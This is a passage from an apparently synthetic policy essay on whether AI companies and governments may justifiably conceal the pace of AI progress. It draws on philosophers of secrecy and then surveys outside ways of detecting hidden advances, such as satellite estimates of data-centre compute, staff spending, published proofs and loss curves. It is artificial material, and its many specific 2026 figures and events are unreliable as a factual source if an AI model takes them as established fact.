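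The difference between the second and third groups measures the harm from candour after the first stage and the harm from being caught keeping a secret after the second. The fourth group shows whether people forgive a secret more easily if they knew all along that it existed.

The researchers could test the fear of hasty laws by asking participants each time whether they support an immediate ban on training stronger models. If support jumped after the news and collapsed within six months, that would support the worry about overreaction. If it lasted, it would look more like a considered opinion. The researchers could also offer participants the chance to write to a legislator or enrol in a free training course, because what people do is better evidence than what they say they would do.

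The study would need about 6,280 people, 1,570 in each of four groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. If 30% dropped out, the researchers would have to recruit about 9,000, which is fewer than Petersen and colleagues recruited.

Researchers could randomise the news itself to learn how people react when their friends, employers and newspapers are reacting too, which a survey can't show. In a study published in 2017, the political scientist Gary King and colleagues persuaded 48 American media outlets to run stories on chosen subjects in randomly selected weeks, and measured how much public discussion of those subjects rose. Local outlets could do the same with reports on the pace of AI progress, while researchers counted letters to legislators, course enrolments and cash withdrawals in each outlet's area. A jump in withdrawals would support the fear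 that such news causes panic, while more letters or enrolments would support the view that the public can use the information.

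## Whether a democracy can consent to a secret about AI progress

Experiments can show how people react to a secret about AI progress, but not whether anyone was entitled to keep it. Even if research established that most people would take the news badly, a company or government that hid the pace of progress would still be deciding for them without asking.

### The accountability problem

Voters control officials mainly by judging what they have done and voting out those they disapprove of. *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* argues that elections can't work as oversight unless citizens have a right to information. Public opinion can't do much either unless people can form their own views.

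In an election, one candidate might promise a legal speed limit on AI development while the other calls it unnecessary. A voter who believes AI is improving at last year's rate may reasonably choose the second. If the government knows the rate has doubled and has kept quiet, it has let her decide without the fact that matters most to her choice. She also can't punish the government for this at the next election, because she doesn't know it happened.

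But voters may also want their government to keep some secrets. Police can't announce the date of a raid, and a testing agency can't publish next year's questions. In *Democratic Secrecy* (Thompson, 1999), the political scientist Dennis Thompson describes this as a conflict within democracy itself, because citizens may approve of a policy that would stop working if officials described it to them first. Asking people to consent to a particular secret gives it away. According to the law professor David Pozen in *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010), Thompson compares this problem to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in physics.

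### Kant's publicity test

The philosopher Immanuel Kant proposed a test for political secrets in his 1795 essay *Perpetual Peace*. He wrote that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with being made public. If officials must hide a principle because everyone it affects would resist it, Kant thought this resistance showed that the principle was unjust.

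The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that Kant meant his publicity test to apply to principles, not individual actions, so he didn't mean it to rule out every secret. He also held that a policy that fails the test is unjust, but one that passes isn't necessarily just.

Taken literally, Kant's test rules out harmless secrets. Police couldn't announce "We will raid the gang's warehouse on Tuesday" without defeating the plan, because the gang would leave before then. They could, however, announce the more general principle "Police may keep the dates of raids secret." Kant doesn't explain how general a principle should be, and an AI company could take advantage of this. "We withhold information when publishing it would do more harm than good" passes easily, but it could cover almost anything.

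Openly tyrannical policies can pass the publicity test too. In one of Kant's examples, a ruler with irresistible power announces that he will execute the leaders of any rebellion. Announcing the plan doesn't frustrate it, because nobody can stop him. Kant accepted that people with decisively superior power have no need to hide their intentions. The test is therefore weakest against the people citizens have most reason to fear, such as the leaders of an AI project so far ahead that no government could restrain them.

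The philosopher David Luban suggested a repair, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers sound. A plan's defeat by publicity would be a sign of injustice only if people had at least partly morally justifiable reasons for the actions that defeated it.

Suppose a company hides its pace because legislators would regulate it if they knew. The plan fails Luban's version of the publicity principle because publicity would defeat it by letting legislators do their job. Publicity would also defeat a plan to hide a training method from competitors who would copy it, but their wish to copy isn't a moral objection. The same redaction could therefore pass or fail depending on the reason for it, and a company may have both reasons at once.

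Kant also offered a less-quoted positive principle, that policies needing publicity to succeed agree with both politics and right. Preparing for faster AI progress is such a policy, since hospitals, banks and workers can't prepare for something they haven't heard about.

### Agreeing to a secret in advance

Thompson addresses the accountability problem by separating a secret from the decision to keep it. The secret can be legitimate if people were able to debate in public whether officials should keep secrets of that kind, and on what general terms. He calls this second-order publicity.

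Unmarked police cars show how the public can consent to a secret. Drivers don't know which cars they are, but they know the police use them, and they can vote against the practice and decide whether to speed. For AI, a legislature could openly debate a law that let companies withhold training methods for a year, named the people who could inspect those methods, and required a public count of how often companies used the exemption. Voters would then know what they had agreed to without seeing the methods themselves.

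Pozen describes the same arrangement as a sequence in which people decide how much openness to give up, live with the secret for a while, and then judge how officials used it. The consent is never fully informed, but it is real, and people can withdraw it.

Thompson also suggests that citizens might consent to some secret policies "if they had the opportunity". *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) quotes this remark and interprets it as an appeal to hypothetical consent. Hypothetical consent is a much weaker justification than actual consent, because the person keeping the secret also imagines what everyone else would say. Pozen points out that an official can't have a solid basis for believing that citizens would consent to a well-hidden secret, because checking would mean telling them about it.

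Companies and governments could rely less on guessing what the public would accept by asking about secrecy in general. They could use a survey or a citizens' assembly to ask whether AI companies should be allowed to withhold their methods for a year, or their rate of progress for three months. Asking this would not reveal the methods or the rate. If most people accepted withholding the methods but not the rate, a company could no longer claim that the public would have agreed to hide the rate.

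### Why deep secrets are harder to justify

A deep secret is one that outsiders don't know to ask about, and Pozen treats the difference between deep and shallow secrets as a matter of degree. A secret is deeper when fewer people know it, when those people are all of one type, and when outsiders know less about what is hidden and take longer to find out.

It matters what kind of people are told a secret, because different people notice different things. Pozen imagines a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign leader. Telling a handful of Justice Department lawyers might change the outcome, because their main job is to enforce the law. Similarly, an AI company might gain less outside judgement by telling 50 more engineers about a secret model than by telling five government lawyers.

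Announcing that some information is secret doesn't make every such secret shallow. During the Second World War, Americans knew that their government was hiding military plans, but this gave them no warning that it was carrying out radiation experiments on people. Similarly, most people who follow AI know that companies have unreleased models. If one of those models had taken over nearly all of its developer's research, knowing that unreleased models exist wouldn't have prepared them for it.

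Pozen also counts a secret as deep if people learn of it just after their chance to influence the decision has passed. A company that reveals a model the day after finishing its successor has told the public about the first model too late.

Pozen finds no good democratic argument for deep secrets. He doubts that people can rationally consent to future actions they cannot anticipate, and he compares a vote to allow such secrets to a vote to give up voting. That leaves the argument that, in an emergency, a deep secret is an evil that may prevent a greater one.

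To show its appeal, he imagines that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention discovers a new virus and says nothing until it knows how serious the outbreak is. If the virus turns out to be harmless, the silence looks wise. But knowing about viruses doesn't make the agency an expert on whether avoiding a panic is worth more than letting people protect themselves. Similarly, an AI company may understand its own growth curve better than anyone, but that doesn't qualify it to weigh the risk of provoking competitors against everyone else's chance to prepare.

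But a shallow secret can still be unacceptable. The law professor Jenny-Brooke Condon draws attention to shallow secrets that conceal illegal or possibly illegal government conduct. People who see a blacked-out page know to ask about it, but that doesn't help them much if nobody has to answer.

### The case for acting in secret

The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought secrecy could sometimes make an action right. As a utilitarian, he judged actions by how much happiness they produced, and some actions produce more if nobody hears about them.

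*The Methods of Ethics* (Sidgwick, 1874) uses lying as an example of an action that secrecy might make right. A few well-judged lies might do good, but if everyone came to believe that such lies were acceptable, people would tell many bad ones and the habit of honesty would decay. Sidgwick concluded that people who believe secrecy can make an action right should mostly keep that belief to themselves.

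An AI case that supports him is easy to construct. Suppose that hiding the pace of AI progress for six months would stop a rival from skipping safety tests and so prevent a disaster. The public would have objected if asked, but many of the objectors would have died without the secret. It seems odd to call the concealment wrong merely because nobody could have announced it.

In *Secrecy in consequentialism*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick by arguing that anyone who judges actions by their consequences must accept that it is sometimes right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly. As Brad Hooker notes in his reply, *Publicity in morality*, they also accept that there are strong reasons for openness in most circumstances.

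Bernard Williams, who wrote about Sidgwick in *The point of view of the universe* (Williams, 2009), called this outlook "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. He objected to an elite ruling by a theory that it hides from the people it rules. Good results wouldn't fully answer his objection, because the elite would still be managing people instead of reasoning with them.

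Williams's criticism applies to AI when a company or government hides both the rate of progress and its principle that such facts should sometimes be secret, for instance by promising full openness while believing that the public can't handle it. Cholbi's *What's wrong with esoteric morality* defines a moral theory as esoteric if its truth would give some people sufficient reason not to embrace it. A growth rate is a fact, not a moral theory, so a company or government can hide it while openly defending that principle.

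Sidgwick's argument also depends on the secret being kept. Suppose that hiding the pace does one unit of good if the public never finds out, and three units of harm through anger and mistrust if it does. Hiding it is worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is below 25%. If 50 people know, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of revealing it in any month, the chance that it comes out within six months is about 26%. If each person's monthly chance is 1%, the six-month chance is about 95%.

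These numbers are made up, but they illustrate why a careful utilitarian would be tempted to tell almost nobody. That would make the secret easier to keep, but it would also lead to a worse decision, because fewer people could point out that the estimate of one unit of good was wrong.

#### Who has to prove their case

In *Secrets* (1983), the philosopher Sissela Bok argues that individuals need some control over what others know about them. But when people with power over others keep a secret, she thinks they must justify keeping it, rather than outsiders having to justify asking about it. Her reason is that secrecy protects the powerful from having their judgement corrected.

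Bok is stricter about lies. Her earlier book *Lying* (1978) starts from a presumption against them. She says a person considering a lie should first look for an honest alternative, then weigh the moral reasons on each side, and then ask what reasonable people would say about those reasons in public.

Whether the pace of AI progress is published could depend entirely on who bears the burden of proof. Nobody has good evidence on whether publishing a growth rate makes rivals race harder, so whichever side has to prove its case will lose. The rate will stay secret if advocates of disclosure have to prove that it is harmless, and the company will have to publish if it has to prove that disclosure is harmful. Bok's rule favours publication. A practical reason to agree with her is that AI companies hold most of the records that could settle the question, so they are better placed than the public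 to prove their case.

### Four kinds of secret

The arguments of Kant, Thompson and Pozen lead to different conclusions about different secrets. In the table, an undisclosed model is one that no outsider knows exists, and a false statement might be an announcement that progress has levelled off when it hasn't.

| Secret | Could the company announce its policy? | Could voters agree to it in advance? | Would people know to ask? |
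|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted methods | Yes, since rivals still couldn't copy them | Yes, as a general rule | Yes |
| Redacted rate | Yes if the worry is rivals, no if it is regulation | Perhaps, but they couldn't easily judge when to end the agreement | Yes |
| Undisclosed model | Only as a warning that such models may exist | Hardly, unless someone outside can inspect it | No |
| False statement | No, because nobody would believe its later figures | Hardly, for the same reason | No, and they would have a reason not to |

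Redacting methods is the easiest form of secrecy to defend, because voters can agree to it, watch how AI affects them, and change their minds without learning how a company trains its models.

An agreement to keep a secret has to end when circumstances change enough, and the rate of AI progress is one of the best signs that they have. Hiding the rate, unlike hiding methods, therefore makes it harder for voters to tell when to reconsider. If they accept a year of secrecy while models are improving slowly, and the pace then doubles, they won't know the main reason to change their minds. A rule could address this by letting a company hide its rate only while it stays below a fixed limit, with an outside body checking. People would then learn that the pace had passed the limit, even if they didn't learn the exact figure.

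Officials asked about an undisclosed model may refuse to confirm or deny that it exists, as a British minister did over Anthropic's reported pause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that such answers can pass Kant's test if the public can discuss the legitimate grounds for them and someone checks that officials aren't using the answers for other purposes. Without that check, officials could give the same answer to protect national security or to spare a minister embarrassment.

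Sidgwick and Pozen disagree most about how deep a secret should be. Competitors who see a redaction know there is something worth looking for, while a well-hidden model or a convincing lie gives them no such clue. Someone who followed Sidgwick and cared only about slowing a dangerous race might therefore prefer the deeper secret, whereas Pozen would prefer the redaction because people can argue about it.

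Consenting to a deception in advance can also make it less useful. Suppose a legislature votes, after a full debate, to let the government publish false growth rates during a military crisis. Bok accepts that a democracy may use deceptive practices its citizens have openly debated and consented to beforehand, and this one might qualify. But foreign governments would have followed the debate too, and would stop believing the published rate as soon as a crisis began. Citizens would also stop believing it, at a time when they might need an accurate rate more than ever.

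### Whether a company can keep the secret on the same terms

Most theories of democratic secrecy are about governments. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* treats citizens as principals and their representatives as agents who act for them and must account to them. A private company is not the public's agent. Nobody expects a soft drink manufacturer to get the public's consent to keep its recipe secret, and people who dislike the secrecy can buy something else.

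A company has a weaker ordinary duty to disclose than a government does, but it also has a weaker claim to keep secrets for the public good. A government can point to a law that allows the secret, legislators who oversee it and an election at which voters can object. *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* examines secret uses of power through the idea that political authority is independent of content, meaning that citizens are supposed to obey a valid law whether or not they agree with it. A company's decision about what the public should know has no comparable authority.

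An AI company may defend a redaction on the grounds that the information is commercially valuable or that publishing it would be dangerous for the world. Anthropic has given both kinds of reason for its METR redactions. The commercial reason is normal for a business. The safety reason is a judgement about the public interest, and a company that relies on it is doing a government's job without the oversight a government is subject to. A company can fairly rely on either reason, but if it cites safety, it should be subject to outside inspection.

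How much power the company has also matters. Customers can switch to another AI model, but they can't avoid the changes that the most advanced AI brings. Bok's presumption against secrecy depends on whether someone has power over others, not on whether they hold public office. If an AI company's decisions can affect national security or millions of jobs, it should have to justify its secrets much as a government does.

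A legislature could give AI companies the authority they lack to conceal their progress. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* argues that the principles behind the public's right to government information also allow the state to limit that right, because legislation has to specify what the right covers. If a law set similar limits for AI companies, voters' representatives would decide what could be kept secret, instead of a company with an interest in hiding it.

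US law on toxic chemicals already works roughly this way. A manufacturer can keep its production process confidential, but it generally can't withhold health and safety studies. Since 2016, companies have had to justify most confidentiality claims, and those claims expire after ten years unless the company renews them. An AI law could treat training methods like the production process and evidence about the pace of progress more like a safety study, with much shorter time limits on confidentiality.

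### What a justified concealment would need

Together, these arguments support five conditions for concealing the pace of AI progress. A secret that does not meet one of them might still do good, but the people it affects would have no reasonable basis for accepting it.

**Necessity.** The secret must prevent a serious harm that no more open alternative could prevent. This follows from Bok's burden of proof, and even a follower of Sidgwick should accept it, since needless secrecy does harm and has no benefits. Embarrassment, a falling share price and the prospect of regulation wouldn't qualify. A general fear of rivals wouldn't qualify either if publishing a rounded figure gave them nothing useful.

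A reason for hiding one fact doesn't justify hiding the facts around it. In 2013, the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a Belgrade organisation that had asked Serbia's intelligence agency for the number of people it had put under electronic surveillance in a year, not their names. Serbia's information commissioner had ordered the agency to answer. Similarly, a company can usually publish a growth rate without revealing how it trained any particular model.

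Someone who doesn't work for the company or agency must be able to see the whole secret and order its release. Access alone isn't enough, as METR found when it read Anthropic's evidence but couldn't publish it. The reviewers should also have different backgrounds, because an engineer can judge whether a passage would help a rival, but a lawyer or legislator may be better at noticing that it would also help the public challenge the company.

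The secret needs an expiry date that lets people learn it while they can still do something about it. If a company plans to hand most of its research over to AI in six months, and a legislature needs four months to pass a law, the secret must expire within two months. An annual review would formally meet Thompson's requirement but come too late to affect the decision. Whoever sets the date should work backwards from the decision people might want to influence.

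People should know what kind of information is secret, who is withholding it and why. *Secret Law* (2018), on legal rules that the US government hides from the public, proposes that public rules govern secret law and that there be no secrets about its scope. Sweden requires government departments to list many of their documents in an official register, even though they can refuse to release particular ones. An AI company could publish a register of its internal models, giving each a number and the date staff first used it. Outsiders would then know that every model in regular use existed, without learning how any of them worked.

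The last condition, giving notice, is the hardest to meet in a real emergency, when even a vague notice might provoke an attack. Pozen suggests that hiding the existence of a policy is less objectionable if officials have clear legal authority, face a crisis, have a narrow and uncontroversial aim, could not disclose the policy without serious harm, and acknowledge what they did as fully and quickly as possible afterwards. A company would rarely have that legal authority, so it would need to take the matter to a government.

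The government should then tell as many kinds of overseer as it safely can. Pozen recommends that officials who can't tell the public inform the other branches of government, or failing that, other agencies, or failing that, more people within their own agency. Especially if a hostile state is likely to find out anyway, the government should inform more overseers than it did during the Manhattan Project, when only a few members of Congress knew what they were funding.

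## Detecting concealment from outside

In early 1942, Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, went to a university library in Voronezh to search Western physics journals for responses to his work. Two years earlier, he and a colleague had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. He found no responses, and he noticed that the leading nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission, which had been one of the busiest subjects in physics in 1939. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to tell Stalin.

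Flyorov was right, but the journals could also have thinned out because many Western physicists had left their usual research for radar and other war work. Soviet officials didn't have to rely on his guess, because spies had already sent Moscow secret British documents about the bomb. When people look for signs that an AI company is hiding fast progress, every clue they find could likewise have another explanation, and they usually have no spies who can confirm which one is correct.

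### Silence

AI companies are also disclosing less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) scores developers on how much they disclose, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies were especially secretive about the data and computing power they used for training. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added new questions and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

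When nearly every company is silent about nearly everything, an outsider can infer little from any one company's silence. A company facing copyright lawsuits has reason to keep quiet about its training data even if its models have stopped improving. Flyorov could learn something from physicists' silence because they had published freely until shortly before.

His method might still work on a smaller scale. Suppose a dozen researchers at one company have regularly published on a training technique, and all of them stop within a few months. If they still work there and their colleagues are still publishing on other subjects, the company may have found that the technique works. If they have left, or the company has banned all papers, their silence is much weaker evidence of this.

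### Buildings and power

Training a leading model takes a huge number of chips, which use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat. The cooling equipment sits outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Construction permits and power connections often leave public records as well.

A government can use this evidence to estimate a rival's computing capacity without its cooperation. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI did so for one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, and a directory entry, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, explain the steps:

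1. **Find the AI buildings.** The site has three zones with nearly identical buildings, but those in the north zone have few cooling towers. Powerful AI chips need much more cooling, so Epoch AI excluded that zone and kept four buildings.
2. **Estimate their power.** The type, size and number of cooling units indicate how much heat each building can shed, and so how much power its computers can use. The total for the four buildings was 286 megawatts.
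3. **Check which are running.** Moving fan blades leave coloured ghosts in satellite images. Epoch AI also looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside. Three of the buildings appeared to be operating.
4. **Allow for empty racks.** Reports put occupancy in the area at about 76%, which leaves about 170 megawatts in use in the three buildings.
5. **Estimate the chips.** Huawei's sales figures, with four months allowed for installation, suggest about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.
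6. **Convert to a common unit.** A 910C does about 0.76 times as much as Nvidia's H100 chip, so the site has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s.

The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, so the top is nearly four times the bottom. Even so, the estimate is precise enough to distinguish Horinger from Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, which has about 14 times Horinger's central figure. If the estimate for Colossus 2 is right, Horinger has between 3% and 12% of its capacity.

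Images taken on different dates also show how fast the site is growing. By Epoch AI's estimates, Horinger had the equivalent of 19,000 H100s in June 2025 and 81,000 in August 2026.

The chips inside the buildings are the hardest part to check, because satellites can't see which ones Huawei installed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that the common unit compares only chips' peak speeds on one type of calculation. That is also a crude measure, because two chips with the same peak speed can perform differently in training if one has slower memory or poorer connections to neighbouring chips.

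One site is also weak evidence of a whole country's capacity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, note that published estimates of China's total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, which a search of Chinese sites won't find. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026, about 12 times the capacity at Horinger.

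Power use can also expose a false statement. In 2025, xAI was seeking a permit for 15 gas turbines at its Memphis data centre, and the city's mayor had said only 15 were running. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit, then released thermal images showing 33 turbines giving off heat.

None of this shows what the computers are doing. A company might use a new data centre to train a secret model, serve paying customers or rent chips to someone else, and all three look much the same from above.

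### Spending

Outsiders can look for concealment by estimating how much computing power a company needs for its public products and subtracting that from its total. A similar estimate for Anthropic, in the leaked investor letter that Patel cited, put the remainder at over 70%. A large remainder doesn't necessarily mean the company has a secret model, because it may have run many failed experiments or bought capacity early for customers it expects next year.

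Spending by a company's staff is a more specific clue. In September, Willison looked at an OpenAI chart showing the dollar value of its researchers' coding agent use. The median researcher's use rose from around $150 a day in early July to about $600 by late August. Willison's best guess was that staff had gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

If the new model cost four times as much to run, the chart would jump even if researchers did no more work. That jump would still support Willison's guess, since staff would have to be using a new model, but a jump caused by lifting limits on staff use would not. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the median reached $2,400 a day in October, and OpenAI said such increases could reflect more activity, a shift to more expensive models, or changes in how the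 models and the software around them behave.

### Results that no public model could produce

A company that publishes a result its public models can't produce reveals that it has something better. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are the clearest examples. Anyone with the right training or software can check a proof, so the company can't have inflated the result by choosing an easy test.

Outsiders can test whether an unreleased model was responsible by giving the same problem to the best public models, but they need to make enough attempts. Suppose a public model has a one in 1,000 chance of solving the problem on each independent attempt. A company that tries 5,000 times has about a 99% chance of seeing it succeed, but an outsider who tries 100 times has only about a 10% chance and may wrongly conclude that the model can't solve the problem. OpenAI used agents on a very large scale for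 its Navier–Stokes proof, so a few failed attempts with a public model would be only weak evidence that an unreleased model was responsible. Human mathematicians may also have supplied an important idea.

A proof also gives a date by which the company had the ability. If outsiders can work out which model produced the proof, and the company later releases that model, they can estimate the internal-external gap. In the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) used the labels on an OpenAI chart to guess that the Navier–Stokes model was either GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model that shared its pretraining. The chart didn't settle which.

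Testing later public models on the same problem is less useful because they may have been trained on the published proof. Outsiders would need new problems of similar difficulty, and the difficulty of an unsolved problem is hard to judge.

### Jumps between releases

If a company's new public model scores far above its last one, the company may have built several better models in between without releasing them, or it may have made a sudden improvement.

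*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. Before any reinforcement learning, they had roughly the same pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Yet GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, so a large jump in capability doesn't require a hidden series of ever larger models.

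In 2026, OpenAI's data had the opposite pattern. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, measured on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Capability indexes had no similar acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers.

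gw thinks public information already explained most of the sudden drop in loss. People in the industry widely believed that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model that it called Spud, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company may therefore have been clearing a backlog, and a steep slope over a few months would then be a poor guide to the next year. Someone who had followed these remarks could have expected a jump, but probably not how large it would be.

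The date of a change is also hard to determine from public scores. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a 90% acceleration in its index in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. Both probably reflect the arrival of reasoning models, but the dates are six months apart, and OpenAI announced its first reasoning model between them. An investigator trying to match a break in the trend to a secret event inside a company could easily pick the wrong event.

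Time horizons can also make a small improvement look like a sudden leap. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people anywhere from two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs to improve much less to go from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold rises.

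For an outsider, a change in the doubling time over several releases is more reliable evidence than one surprising score. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, whereas a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

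Outsiders can sometimes infer more from a redacted document than its publisher states. METR's graph of Anthropic's progress included unreleased models under labels such as "Model 2". dprkay noticed that two of them had the same dates as public models and concluded that they were probably different versions of those models. Each one's score differed from that of the public model with the same date by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace.

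### How much to believe a signal

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a signal should change someone's mind. Suppose you start with a 20% probability that a company has a "hidden advance", meaning that its best internal model is at least a year ahead of its best public one. You then see a signal that appears 60% of the time when there is a hidden advance and 15% of the time when there isn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hidden advance rises to 50%.

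Imagine 100 companies like this one. Twenty have a hidden advance, and 12 of those give off the signal. The other 80 don't have one, but 12 of them give off the signal anyway. Half of the 24 companies with the signal therefore have a hidden advance, so the probability rises from 20% to 50%:

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 0.5

The result depends on how often the signal appears in each case, which companies can influence:

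| Situation | Chance of the signal with an advance | Chance of the signal without one | Probability of an advance after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60% | 15% | 50% |
| Companies hide their advances well | 20% | 15% | 25% |
| Companies without an advance pretend to have one | 60% | 40% | 27% |

In the original example, the absence of the signal lowers the probability from 20% to about 11%. If companies hide their advances well, the same absence lowers it only to 19%.

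A second signal with the same rates would raise the probability from 50% to 80% if it were independent of the first. But signals often aren't independent. A company with a popular new product will buy more chips, use more power and spend more money, and someone who counted these as three independent clues would become far too confident.

The 60% and 15% here are invented, but investigators could replace them with real figures. After each model release, investigators could find out when the company's staff first had the model and check which signals had appeared by then. They could also count how often the same signals appeared when nothing was being hidden. Companies would have to disclose when their staff first had each model, and the estimates would be rough for years because there are only a few leading companies.

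### When companies exaggerate

Outsiders can also make the opposite mistake and believe in an advance that isn't there. A company gains investors, recruits and customers by seeming to move fast, and the press can add to the impression. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) ran in TechRadar with a summary about researchers "burning up to $23,000 a day" on coding agents. OpenAI had valued its staff's use at the prices it charges customers, so the figure wasn't the company's actual cost.

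Naam thinks popular charts also exaggerate how fast AI is improving at real work. For the same model, he calculated a 33-fold gap at an 80% success rate between benchmark-based horizons and OpenAI's internal figure. When he instead used the best benchmark performance as of 1 September, the gap was 133-fold, with a horizon of 26.7 hours on the benchmark and about 12 minutes in OpenAI's internal figure.

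Naam took his OpenAI data from *Research acceleration*, which the company published on 18 November 2026. The report's findings are more mixed than his conclusion suggests. In March, according to EconoTimes, agents completed 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help. In October, they completed 46%. Over the same period, the rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%.

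These four numbers are enough for a rough calculation of the time horizon. The method is to take the middle of each range (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours) and fit the same kind of curve that METR uses:

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% row is especially uncertain because it extends the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes, but it comes close to Naam's 12 minutes. It also suggests how he and the people he criticises could both be reading real data. OpenAI's agents were improving quickly at tasks they sometimes completed, and much more slowly at tasks they could do reliably. The five-month doubling time at the 50% level is close to the four months that Newsroom America gives for METR's benchmark tasks.

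Naam therefore has a strong case that the charts overstate the length of the tasks a company can safely hand to AI, but a weaker case that AI is improving slowly at real work. He answers several objections, including that some tasks may be impossible. If 15% of a company's tasks were impossible for anyone, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to succeed at 80% overall. The agent could then improve a great deal while its 80% horizon barely changed.

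OpenAI warned that the figures don't isolate changes in ability, because researchers may have changed which tasks they gave agents. The figures understate progress if researchers handed over harder work as the agents improved, and overstate it if they learned to pick tasks that suited the agents.

The least flattering numbers are probably the most trustworthy. OpenAI estimated that its agents succeeded without help only 25% of the time when writing code to run and serve models, and a company trying to impress investors wouldn't invent that figure. Four days later OpenAI published a sevenfold acceleration in pretraining, which it is unlikely to have done if it wanted to look slow to discourage regulation.

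Naam favors disclosure, as do many people who think progress is dangerously fast. He praises OpenAI for publishing its data and calls Anthropic's redaction of METR's evidence "irresponsible". Outsiders need internal data as much to show that a company is exaggerating as to show that it is hiding something.

### Progress that leaves no physical trace

The main weakness of outside detection is that it can miss better algorithms, because they need no new buildings. Suppose a company's computing power triples every year and better methods also triple what it gets from each chip, so its effective computing power rises ninefold a year. If better methods instead multiplied the output of each chip by nine, effective computing power would rise 27-fold a year, but the satellite images, permits and electricity use would be the same.

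Gains in computing efficiency may account for much of the recent acceleration in AI research. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the commentator Tenobrus calls them a very large part of it. Using AI to speed up research would tend to make concealment harder to detect, since AI that writes code and designs experiments can improve methods much sooner than anyone can build a power station.

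*AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) summarises a proposal by Our World in Data, a website that publishes statistics on global problems, for companies to publish how much computing power they used to train each model. This would help show whether AI progress comes mostly from more computing power or from better methods. If it comes mostly from computing power, the time it takes to build chip factories and data centres limits how fast AI can improve. Progress could be much faster if better methods explain most of it.

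Outsiders currently can't tell whether developers are concealing the pace of AI progress. Our World in Data's chart *Computation used to train notable AI models* separates figures that developers reported from those that Epoch AI estimated. Ritchie writes that the estimates can be off by a factor of 30 and that half of the models have no estimate, including almost every leading model from the past year. If training compute grew fivefold a year, a 30-fold error would equal about two years of growth, which is far too large an error for anyone to notice a sudden improvement in methods.

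Companies already calculate these figures for regulators, so publishing them would take little extra work. A reader commenting on Ritchie's article objected that companies might count differently and that a calculation on an old chip isn't equivalent to one on a new chip. A shared counting rule would fix much of this problem. But the figure for one training run leaves out the experiments that led to that run, and companies might publish nothing about models they never release.

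Pretraining loss is a more direct measure of better methods, and both leading companies have now published theirs. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote that publishing it gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this concern. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer responded by releasing Anthropic's own curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that companies rarely share such data and that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage that turned a model like GPT-4o into one like o3.

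A better training method can fit in a few files. Outsiders usually discover it only when a company describes it, sells a model that depends on it, or fails to keep it secret. Until then, only people who have seen the files or their results can report it.

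## What staff and legal duties bring to light

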